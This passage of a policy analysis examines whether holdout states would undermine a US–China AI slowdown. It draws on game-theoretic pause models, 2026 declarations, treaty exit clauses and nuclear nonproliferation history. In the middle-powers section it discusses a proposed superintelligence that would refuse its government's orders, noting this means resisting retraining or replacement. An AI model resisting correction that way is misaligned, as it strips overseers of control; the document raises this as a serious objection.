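The treaty still had to get past that point. Its minimum participation rule kept it from taking effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so countries could sign early without fear of being the only ones to pay. Money also helped, as China and India joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs.

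The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders would work in a similar way, but it would put the most pressure on states that want to race and hardly any on passive ones. A minimum participation rule for a slowdown would work better if it counted chips and suppliers rather than countries. For example, the two powers could agree that the limits take effect only once Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have joined. This would reassure everyone that no rival could easily replace its chips, but it would also let each of the four delay the agreement to get a better deal.

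Ozone was an easier problem than AI because chemical companies developed substitutes within a few years, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use whatever others did. Tran adds that AI is less tangible than ozone-depleting chemicals, changes faster and depends more on private companies. Even the Montreal Protocol's members gave up on banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, because customs officers couldn't identify them. A coalition trying to ban AI services based on forbidden training would have the same trouble, since a model's answers don't show how much computing was used to train it.

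### When one racer is enough

In Barrett's example, countries' efforts add up, so one country joining or leaving makes only a small difference. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different case, a low island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land and the lowest stretch determines how badly everyone floods. He used the term "weakest link" for goods like this flood protection. Free riding is less tempting here because a family that neglects its wall gets flooded too. Each family has good reason to build as high as the others, as long as it trusts them to do their part.

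A slowdown is a weakest-link good if one project anywhere could cause a catastrophe that nobody else could prevent. MIRI's team assumes this when it argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's caution. Even then, only states that can reach the dangerous capability count, so a country three years behind can't be the weakest link in a one-year pause. Cyberattacks fit the description less well because each additional attacker adds to the damage and good defences can limit it. Unlike a careless family, a racer also expects to profit from the gap it leaves.

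If one racer is enough, the number of states able to race matters a great deal. Suppose each of n states independently has a chance x of racing. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

If 20 states each independently have a 5 per cent chance of racing, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. For nine states, the number of strong candidates considered earlier, it is 37 per cent, and for four it is 19 per cent. Halving each state's chance of racing would lower the figure for 20 states only to 40 per cent. The coalition would gain more by keeping 16 of them from acquiring the means to race, which would lower it to 19 per cent.

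None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody knows x. They also depend on how long the slowdown lasts. If each state had a 5 per cent chance of racing each year, the chance that at least one of four would race within ten years would be 87 per cent. But with the stronger state's odds, a state that raced would reach its goal only 16 per cent of the time. If each of the four had a single 5 per cent chance of racing, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 3 per cent. For 20 states it would be 15 per cent.

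The least realistic assumption is that states decide independently. They buy chips from the same companies, watch the same great powers and react to each other. Suppose a serious crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each state's chance of racing is 32 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it does not. Each state's overall chance of racing is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 states races falls from 64 to 40 per cent. For four states, it falls from 19 to 15 per cent.

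In the crisis, about six of the 20 states would race at the same time, and a coalition able to stop one programme might not be able to stop six. But stopping the first attempt could make other governments less likely to race.

### What governments have signed in 2026

Many non-frontier governments have called for tighter control of frontier AI this year, though mostly in ways that demand little of them. Finland and Norway led the broadest appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution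 that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call's signatories don't ask anyone to slow down or offer to limit their own work. Few of them have large developers, so most of the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies. But by signing, governments as different as Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates accepted the idea of international verification, which a slowdown would need. The signatories also ask governments to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and many of them would presumably want that access in return for joining a slowdown.

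The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, but they don't promise to stop publishing weights. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA called the declaration weak. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

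France is meanwhile investing in its own AI capacity. On 2 December, the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for sovereign European AI research, alongside Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), an appeal about competitiveness. A government can sincerely want both safe AI and its own AI, but a slowdown could force it to choose between them. Nothing France has signed so far requires that choice.

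Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, includes more of the states that control chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates its founding declaration to 11 December 2025 and lists South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the Emirates among the early members, with Taiwan as a guest. In November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the signatories want to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the declaration as a shared effort to protect supply chains amid competition with China.

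The table shows which documents the nine strongest candidates have signed. For the Finnish-Norwegian call it counts signatures up to 21 September.

| State | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |
| France | No, though the European Commission signed | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
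| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the nine have signed at least one agreement, so few seem to want to stay outside international arrangements altogether. But more of them have signed the declaration on protecting technology than have signed either of the two on safety. Pax Silica could help a coalition track chips, because its members already discuss export security with Washington. Making it part of a shared slowdown would be difficult while China is its target. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

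China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

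None of the nine candidates is named in these reports as a founder of the Chinese organisation, but the organisation could still help a slowdown. China is better placed than the United States to bring Russia, which has developers and smuggled chips, into an agreement. Kazakhstan joined the organisation and also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so a government can work with both camps.

### What middle powers could do instead

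Middle powers are advanced economies with some influence over AI but no frontier developers of their own. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests thinking of them as the G20 without the United States and China. Middle-power governments don't have to wait for an offer from the two powers, and researchers have proposed several strategies for them.

One proposal would have middle powers start a ban on superintelligence without either superpower. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economy and its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and would jointly raise penalties as an outsider's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme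 cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As more countries joined, each superpower would have more reason to join before its rival did.

This plan borrows the two main features of the Montreal Protocol, but its threshold is much lower than the two-thirds of consumption that the protocol required. A coalition with a fifth of the world's economy would probably suffer more in a trade war with the United States than the United States would. The threat of force against a nuclear power is hardly believable. The plan's proposers concede that even total isolation might not stop a superpower that thought it was close to winning. The plan would be more realistic if the United States and China had already agreed to slow down, because the penalties would then fall on smaller states.

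Forethought recommends bargaining with Washington instead. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first and wants middle powers to exchange chips, data centres and diplomatic support for guaranteed access to frontier models. They would need a believable alternative, and Forethought proposes selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Forethought says they should also press for a superintelligence that would refuse to help any country crush them.

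Forethought's own analysis raises serious doubts. A superintelligence that reliably refused such orders would have to resist being retrained or replaced by its own government, which would mean permanently handing power to AI. Stronger middle powers could also make war or reckless competition more likely. One reader asked whether these states would act as a bloc or make separate deals with the United States. Separate deals seem more likely, given how much the nine candidates have differed in what they have signed so far.

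*In the Race for AI Supremacy* notes that both strategies are vulnerable because middle powers depend on the two great powers for computing, model weights and AI services, and either power could cut them off. The article understates the bargaining power of supplier states, since American companies can't make their chips without them. Canada and Britain have no comparable control over the supply chain.

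A third strategy is for middle powers to develop frontier models together, which would make them competitors in the AI race. Uppsala University (2026) presents Abecassis and colleagues' proposed partnership as a way to avoid either depending on foreign AI or limiting its use and falling behind economically and militarily. Forethought advises against trying because it doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States. A slowdown would weaken that objection because the level they had to reach would stay fixed.

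A slowdown would also take away much of the middle powers' bargaining power. Forethought's plan works only while the United States fears that its partners might turn to China. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI together, a middle power could no longer win concessions from one by threatening to side with the other, and it might conclude that the agreement had left it dependent on both. Guaranteed access to the coalition's models would then be worth more to it than a share of the monitoring costs, and its decision to join might depend on that access.

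## Would one holdout make the great powers give up?

A holdout could end a slowdown without reaching the frontier if its progress led the United States or China to expect the other to leave. The two powers would already be watching each other for cheating, and a third country's progress would give each one more reason to doubt the other. The amount of doubt needed to end their agreement depends on how stable it was before the holdout appeared.

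### How long two rivals can keep a pause

Gan examines that stability in a game between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the country making the choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

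These payoffs follow from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances alone undetected and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so both advance and get 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 each.

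Monitoring makes a secret advance risky. If the other country discovers it within the response window, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets a payoff of only 1.0. For a cheating follower, that window is the time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader. If monitoring would produce m findings a month on average, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once m reaches 0.383/w. When the pause begins, the window is 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month is enough. That gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time, but the cheat would lose enough if caught to make cheating not worth the risk.

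Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of m, each country would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because the follower keeps adding chips. It falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

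| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |

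The planned pause in the example is 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until the scheduled restart is too close for a cheater to catch up before it. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so none of these dates is a forecast. The more dependable result is that an agreement gets harder to sustain as computing grows, and that low monitoring costs and a quick response prolong it the most.

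### What a third country does to their confidence

Gan's model has no third country, but a holdout can still affect the outcome by changing what each power expects the other to do. Even with good monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in the model, because each country does better by advancing if it expects the other to advance.

Gan doesn't calculate how much suspicion this takes, but it can be worked out from the payoffs. Suppose both countries monitor as much as they are willing to. At the start, the follower does better by complying if it thinks the chance that the leader will cheat is below 64 per cent. That limit falls to 40 per cent after a year and 8 per cent after 18 months. With only the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, the limit is zero, so any suspicion makes advancing the better choice. News of a holdout's progress that the two governments could ignore in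 the first months might therefore end the agreement in the second year, even if the holdout was still far behind.

A holdout could also make cooperation less valuable. Suppose its programme raises the chance of catastrophe under a pause from 10 to 15 per cent. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.35, the shortest workable response window grows from 6.89 to 9.8 months, and the agreement lasts about eight months instead of 18.9. But this assumes that the holdout is dangerous only while the powers pause. If it adds five percentage points to the risk in every outcome, including a race, the agreement lasts slightly longer, until about month 22, because neither power can escape the added danger by leaving. The holdout's effect on the agreement therefore depends on how much danger it adds during a pause compared with a race, where it would have better models to copy.

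Fear of a race can also keep the great powers in the agreement. In Gan's simulations, a race that begins when the pause would have begun ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so a holdout would find it hard to frighten the leader into racing. But the follower would also have no reason to believe the leader's threat to restart, which is what deters it from cheating. In that version, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

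### Whose chips are growing?

The response window shrinks because the follower's computing grows, so a holdout that can't get new chips puts much less time pressure on the participants. The next table shows how long Gan's follower and the weak mid-sized state from the earlier catch-up examples would each need to reach the frozen frontier if they waited before starting. The mid-sized state is a steady 18 months behind and does its own research at a twentieth of the frontier's former speed. The "supplied" state doubles its computing every six months, while the "cut off" state loses a fifth of its chips each year.

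| Years of waiting | Gan's follower (months) | Supplied state (months) | Cut-off state (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 34 | 65 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 27 | 67 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 22 | 70 |
| 4 | – | 11 | 74 |
| 5 | – | 7 | 77 |

The last two columns extend Gan's reasoning. They leave out lucky breakthroughs and any help the state gets from better models, but the difference between them is still large. The supplied state takes about five years to become as urgent a problem as Gan's follower, while the cut-off state becomes slightly less urgent each year.

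A holdout that raced from the first day would leave less time. If the participants wanted seven months to respond, they would have to act by about month 27 against the supplied state and by month 58 against the cut-off one. But in Gan's main example, the agreement between the two powers fails at month 18.9, so their fear of each other ends the slowdown before a weak holdout can. If cheaper monitoring lets the powers trust each other until month 31.8, the deadline for responding to the supplied state comes first. Chip controls on outsiders therefore help most when a coalition has already solved its monitoring problem.

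A holdout as strong as South Korea might be with all its planned chips would start closer to the later years in the middle column. The participants could also agree to build fewer chips, which would make the window between them shrink more slowly. It would stop shrinking if the follower's computing stopped growing.

### Moving slowly instead of racing

If participants decided that a holdout was getting too close, they still would not have to return to full speed. Gan shows that a leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, because copying alone can't carry the follower past the leader.

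To stay ahead of Gan's follower, which stands for a power like China, the leader needs to move at 13 per cent of its full speed at the same level of capability. A leader that normally devotes half its computing to capability research could do this using 0.86 per cent of its computing. With 0.5 per cent, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. A sensible leader would go faster than the minimum, because at that speed the follower ends up almost level and the leader has no time to respond to anything unexpected.

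How much faster follows from the catch-up formula. If the follower's own research runs at speed a and diffusion closes a share d of the gap each month, a leader that wants a permanent response window of T months has to move at

v = a × e^(dT)

To keep a seven-month window against the weak holdout (a = 0.05, d = 0.053), the participants would have to advance at about 7 per cent of the frontier's former speed. Against a stronger holdout (a = 0.2) that is also a steady 18 months behind, they would need 27 per cent. They could stop completely for about 50 months in the weak case and 29 in the strong one before creeping forward.

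This works only while the holdout's own research stays slow. If its computing doubled every six months, the minimum speed would double every year, from 5 per cent at the start to 80 per cent after four years, which would barely be a slowdown. A slow advance therefore depends on cutting off the holdout's chips.

A slow advance would also keep the participants ahead but wouldn't stop the holdout from reaching dangerous capabilities. In the weak case, the lead would shrink to less than half a month of progress at the old frontier speed. The holdout would need seven months to cover that distance, but its models would be almost as capable as the participants'. If models at that level were dangerous in anyone's hands, the participants could take little reassurance from such a small lead.

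Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, includes a jointly managed advance of this kind. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two powers would raise a ceiling on capabilities together and at the same rate, pausing only when AI had reached the level of top human experts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project rejected a complete shutdown partly because it thought people would need to see some benefit along the way. However, inspectors would find a speed limit harder to check than a ban, because they could not treat every frontier training run as a violation and the two sides would have to agree on how to measure progress.

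How the participants slow down also matters. Gan simulated several rules for a leader whose follower keeps racing. Reserving 5 per cent of computing for capability research and 25 per cent for safety cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 41. A monthly cap on risk raised it to 97 per cent, and making researchers use older models raised it to 87. Those two rules slow the leader mostly late in development, when models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. The percentages depend on Gan's assumption that unrestrained development would lead to catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, and they would change if the follower were much weaker than China. But they are a good reason for participants to spread the slowdown evenly rather than concentrate it at the end.

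### Fear, lobbying and excuses

Governments would act on estimates of a holdout's progress, and such estimates have been badly wrong before. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Intelligence services get more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one, and a secretive holdout would give them little evidence to rule out worst-case guesses.

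Even if analysts greatly overestimated the weak holdout's computing, they would have time to check the estimate. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing, so crediting the holdout with 16 times its real research computing would shorten its estimated catch-up time only from 57 months to 36. A rumoured algorithmic breakthrough would be much harder to rule out, because counting chips could not disprove it, and the rumour could alarm both capitals within days.

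AI companies would have strong reasons to spread such worries, since a slowdown would leave them with expensive chips and staff they couldn't fully use. They would also know more about a foreign competitor's models than most officials. Finke expects interested parties to concentrate their efforts on when an agreement comes up for renewal. A holdout would then give AI companies a patriotic argument for letting it lapse. If they were confident that governments would do so, they could spend the agreement's last months preparing to expand.

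A government that already wanted to leave could use the holdout as an excuse. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002, he cited the danger of "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", although the states he meant were outside the treaty and could not match either member's arsenal. Bush also argued that the Soviet Union's collapse had changed the situation, and his administration wanted missile defences anyway, so it's hard to say how much the outside states mattered.

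A government's response to a holdout would help show whether its fear was genuine. If it was worried about a weak holdout, it could propose that both powers raise the limits slightly, since a slow advance would keep them ahead. If it went straight back to racing instead, it probably had other motives. The two powers could make a holdout a less convincing excuse for racing by agreeing in advance how to assess one and how much progress it would have to make to justify a higher limit.

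Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a deal like Plan A depends on both governments remaining convinced that a fast race would be unacceptably dangerous, but presidents change and public support may fade. No assessment would solve this problem. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a similar point about monitoring, which can show whether a state is complying but can't give it a reason to keep complying as the balance of power changes. A new leader who had never shared the original fear of a race would need only slight pressure from a holdout to abandon the deal.

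### How a treaty could let members leave

In a study of exit clauses presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed a limit on training compute, and that some non-signatories have smaller but real AI capabilities. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members then couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

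Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because of the non-signatories, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit before that state can overtake them. Finke uses Epoch AI's figures, which put the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far at about four months. The notice period matches the shorter time.

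Notice periods in other treaties vary widely. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, its successor New START required three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke's four months is shorter than the notice periods in about 70% of the agreements in a sample of 86.

Four months is a cautious choice for this scenario. After building a data centre, the state would need another 90 days for a training run, bringing the total to seven months, and it would still need the methods and staff to use the computing power well. Few outsiders could build at record speed, since even the Emirates typically need about 22 months. Finke also assumes that members can't predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing, but if they tracked chip sales, they would have warning long before construction began.

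The same notice period would be too long for a breach by the other great power. In Gan's game, each month a country must wait before restarting lengthens the response window it needs. With a four-month wait, the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 months to 10.89, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that about four months into the pause. A treaty would therefore need to let members respond immediately when inspectors confirm that a member has cheated, but require notice when the problem is an outsider's progress. During the notice period, members could check the evidence and consider a higher limit before anyone left.

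Leaving out the exit clause might not keep members in. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw in narrow circumstances after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories is a likely example of such a change. The argument would be weaker if the drafters had openly discussed holdouts, because a state could hardly claim that the parties had not foreseen one. A clear exit clause with a notice period would probably do less damage than a dispute about whether a departure was legal.

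### How likely is a collapse?

Plan A puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent, or an average of about 6 per cent a year, according to Friedman. The estimate covers every cause, including quarrels between the two powers, so it doesn't show how much damage a holdout would do. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, argues on Astral Codex Ten that other countries' participation isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. Friedman thinks this underrates states such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have interests and bargaining power of their own. Alexander bases his worry about collapse on arms control between rivals, such as New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and which expired in 2026.

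A collapse of the deal would be worse the later it came. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that computing power would keep growing during a deal, so a race that resumed afterwards might start with ten or even a hundred times as much. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that AI's rapid self-improvement would run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. This gives both powers a strong reason not to abandon a slowdown over a distant holdout. But if either came to believe that the deal was ending anyway, it would have a much stronger reason to start racing first.

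Plan A proposes that if the agreement breaks down, the two powers destroy the data centres built since it began, so that they return to roughly where they started. That would work less well if a holdout had caused the breakdown, because the holdout would keep all its chips. The powers would still have far more computing capacity than any single outsider, but they would have to give up part of their lead when they were most afraid of losing it, and they might well refuse.

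## What happened when smaller states resisted nuclear and export controls?

Great powers have spent about 60 years trying to keep nuclear weapons from smaller states, and most states that considered building them never did. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one (the paper's co-publisher gives 16), and ten acquired deliverable weapons.

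About a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons acquired them, as did well over half of those that launched a programme. The second figure is high partly because the ten that succeeded include the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody was in a position to stop. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

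Under the NPT, five countries may keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament.

### Why the superpowers worked together

Some scholars see the NPT as a bargain that most states accepted willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states would rather live without nuclear weapons than in a world where everyone has them, so they comply as long as they expect their rivals to stay unarmed. A few states want the bomb regardless. The superpowers have to coerce them, and can manage this only if such states are rare.

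Voluntary compliance and coercion depend on each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 countries could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce at most five. If three are determined to build one, the superpowers stop them and the other 27 can safely go without. If ten are determined, at least five succeed, their neighbours start to reconsider going without, and the superpowers have even more countries to stop.

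The model also depends on both superpowers taking part. In a roundtable on nonproliferation policy by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe explains that if the United States let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same. Neither superpower would gain much advantage over the other, and both would lose influence over their newly armed allies. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help, and a committee advising President Johnson concluded that the United States could stop the spread of nuclear weapons only with Soviet cooperation.

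Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned this from France and China, which became much harder to manage once they had nuclear weapons. As evidence, they document how Washington and Moscow privately coordinated to negotiate and enforce the treaty. They also test the model against a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had not found.

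In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about the cause. He argues that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe, above all a West Germany without the bomb. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. In Nuti's view, each superpower enforced the rules when it had no more urgent priority.

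Both accounts imply that, in a slowdown, the United States and China would each have to put pressure on its own friends, even when it needed them for something else. China would be unlikely to help enforce limits that South Korea and the Emirates could ignore with American approval, and the United States would expect China to restrain Russia.

Today's great powers may be less able to do this. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the sources of American influence over nuclear policy are weakening, so Washington will have to offer more for agreements that it finds harder to keep. The Quincy Institute warned in January 2026 that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would push other states to arm themselves, though it thinks all three still have good reason to cooperate.

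### Two allies that gave in

The table sets out six cases, with approximate dates.

| State | Time taken | Main outside supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 5 years, to 1976 | French plutonium plant, never delivered | Stopped |
| Taiwan | About 20 years, on and off, to 1988 | Canadian research reactor | Stopped |
| India | About 10 years, to 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Tested |
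| Pakistan | About 15 years to a usable device, 26 to a test in 1998 | Stolen Dutch designs, European parts, Chinese help | Tested |
| Libya | About 6 years with its main supplier, to 2003 | The Khan network | Gave up |
| North Korea | About 26 years, to 2006 | Mostly its own reactor and uranium | Tested |

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops. Burr (2017) uses declassified documents to trace the American response in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Park needed plutonium, so his government negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials worked this out in the autumn of 1974.

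US officials approached the sellers, Canada and France, before they approached South Korea. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and used the deal to press President Park to ratify the NPT, which he did in April 1975. A French official remarked that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales", and that France would accept a cancellation if someone reimbursed the company that had the contract.

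Seoul resisted at first. Its acting foreign minister insisted that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. A senior American diplomat then pointed out that the plant could produce about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, and the South Korean ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

The United States could also withhold money. In a 1975 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott suggested warning Seoul that it could lose a loan for its second American-built reactor. According to a later memo in the National Security Archive, $249 million in credits was at risk. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* reports that South Korea held out for compensation before formally giving up in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that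 the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

The programme lingered for several more years. By 1978 Seoul could get a reprocessing plant only by building one itself, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and needed American support, scrapped what was left of the programme. In 1981 President Reagan promised to keep American troop levels steady, which dealt with the fear that had started it.

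Taiwan depended on the United States even more, but took longer to stop. It had bought a research reactor from Canada that could make enough plutonium for two bombs a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes three confrontations in three years. In 1976 Taipei promised to give up reprocessing. In 1977 inspectors found suspicious work at Taiwan's main nuclear institute, and Washington made the institute redirect its research. In 1978 Washington saw signs of a secret uranium programme and obtained another promise. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment.

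Ten years later Taiwan tried again. The CIA had recruited agents inside the institute, including its deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who disappeared from Taiwan in January 1988. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) named Chang as the informant who revealed a secret plant that could have separated plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the plant and shut down the reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* credits the inspections and restrictions of the 1970s with making it possible to stop this second attempt.

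Both governments could give way without admitting that they had wanted a bomb, because the equipment also had civilian uses. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly 2021) argues that this makes coercion easier, since a government that never confessed to cheating looks less weak when it stops. A coalition could give a holdout the same way out by accepting its claim that a large cluster was for weather forecasting and asking only that inspectors be allowed to check that it was used that way.

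### India's test and the suppliers' club

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion and had never signed the NPT, so it could deny breaking any promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the United States later stopped supplying reactor fuel, but India already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the people to run them.

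The main effect was on other countries. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 to agree on common rules for nuclear exports and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published its guidelines in 1978, according to its *The History of the NSG*. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* notes that the members applied the rules to all importing countries, not just those outside the NPT. France, which had not joined the treaty, thought restricting such exports was politically dangerous and joined the group only after Kissinger gave assurances, according to the Wilson Center.

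Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains that nuclear suppliers needed a common position because, without a cartel, more of them enter the market and compete, and buyers can play one off against another. In 1973, for example, Taiwan had been talking to both Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A state holding out against an AI slowdown would have less choice of chip suppliers, since TSMC makes nearly all the best chips. This makes a chip cartel easier to organise than a nuclear one, but more dependent on a single member.

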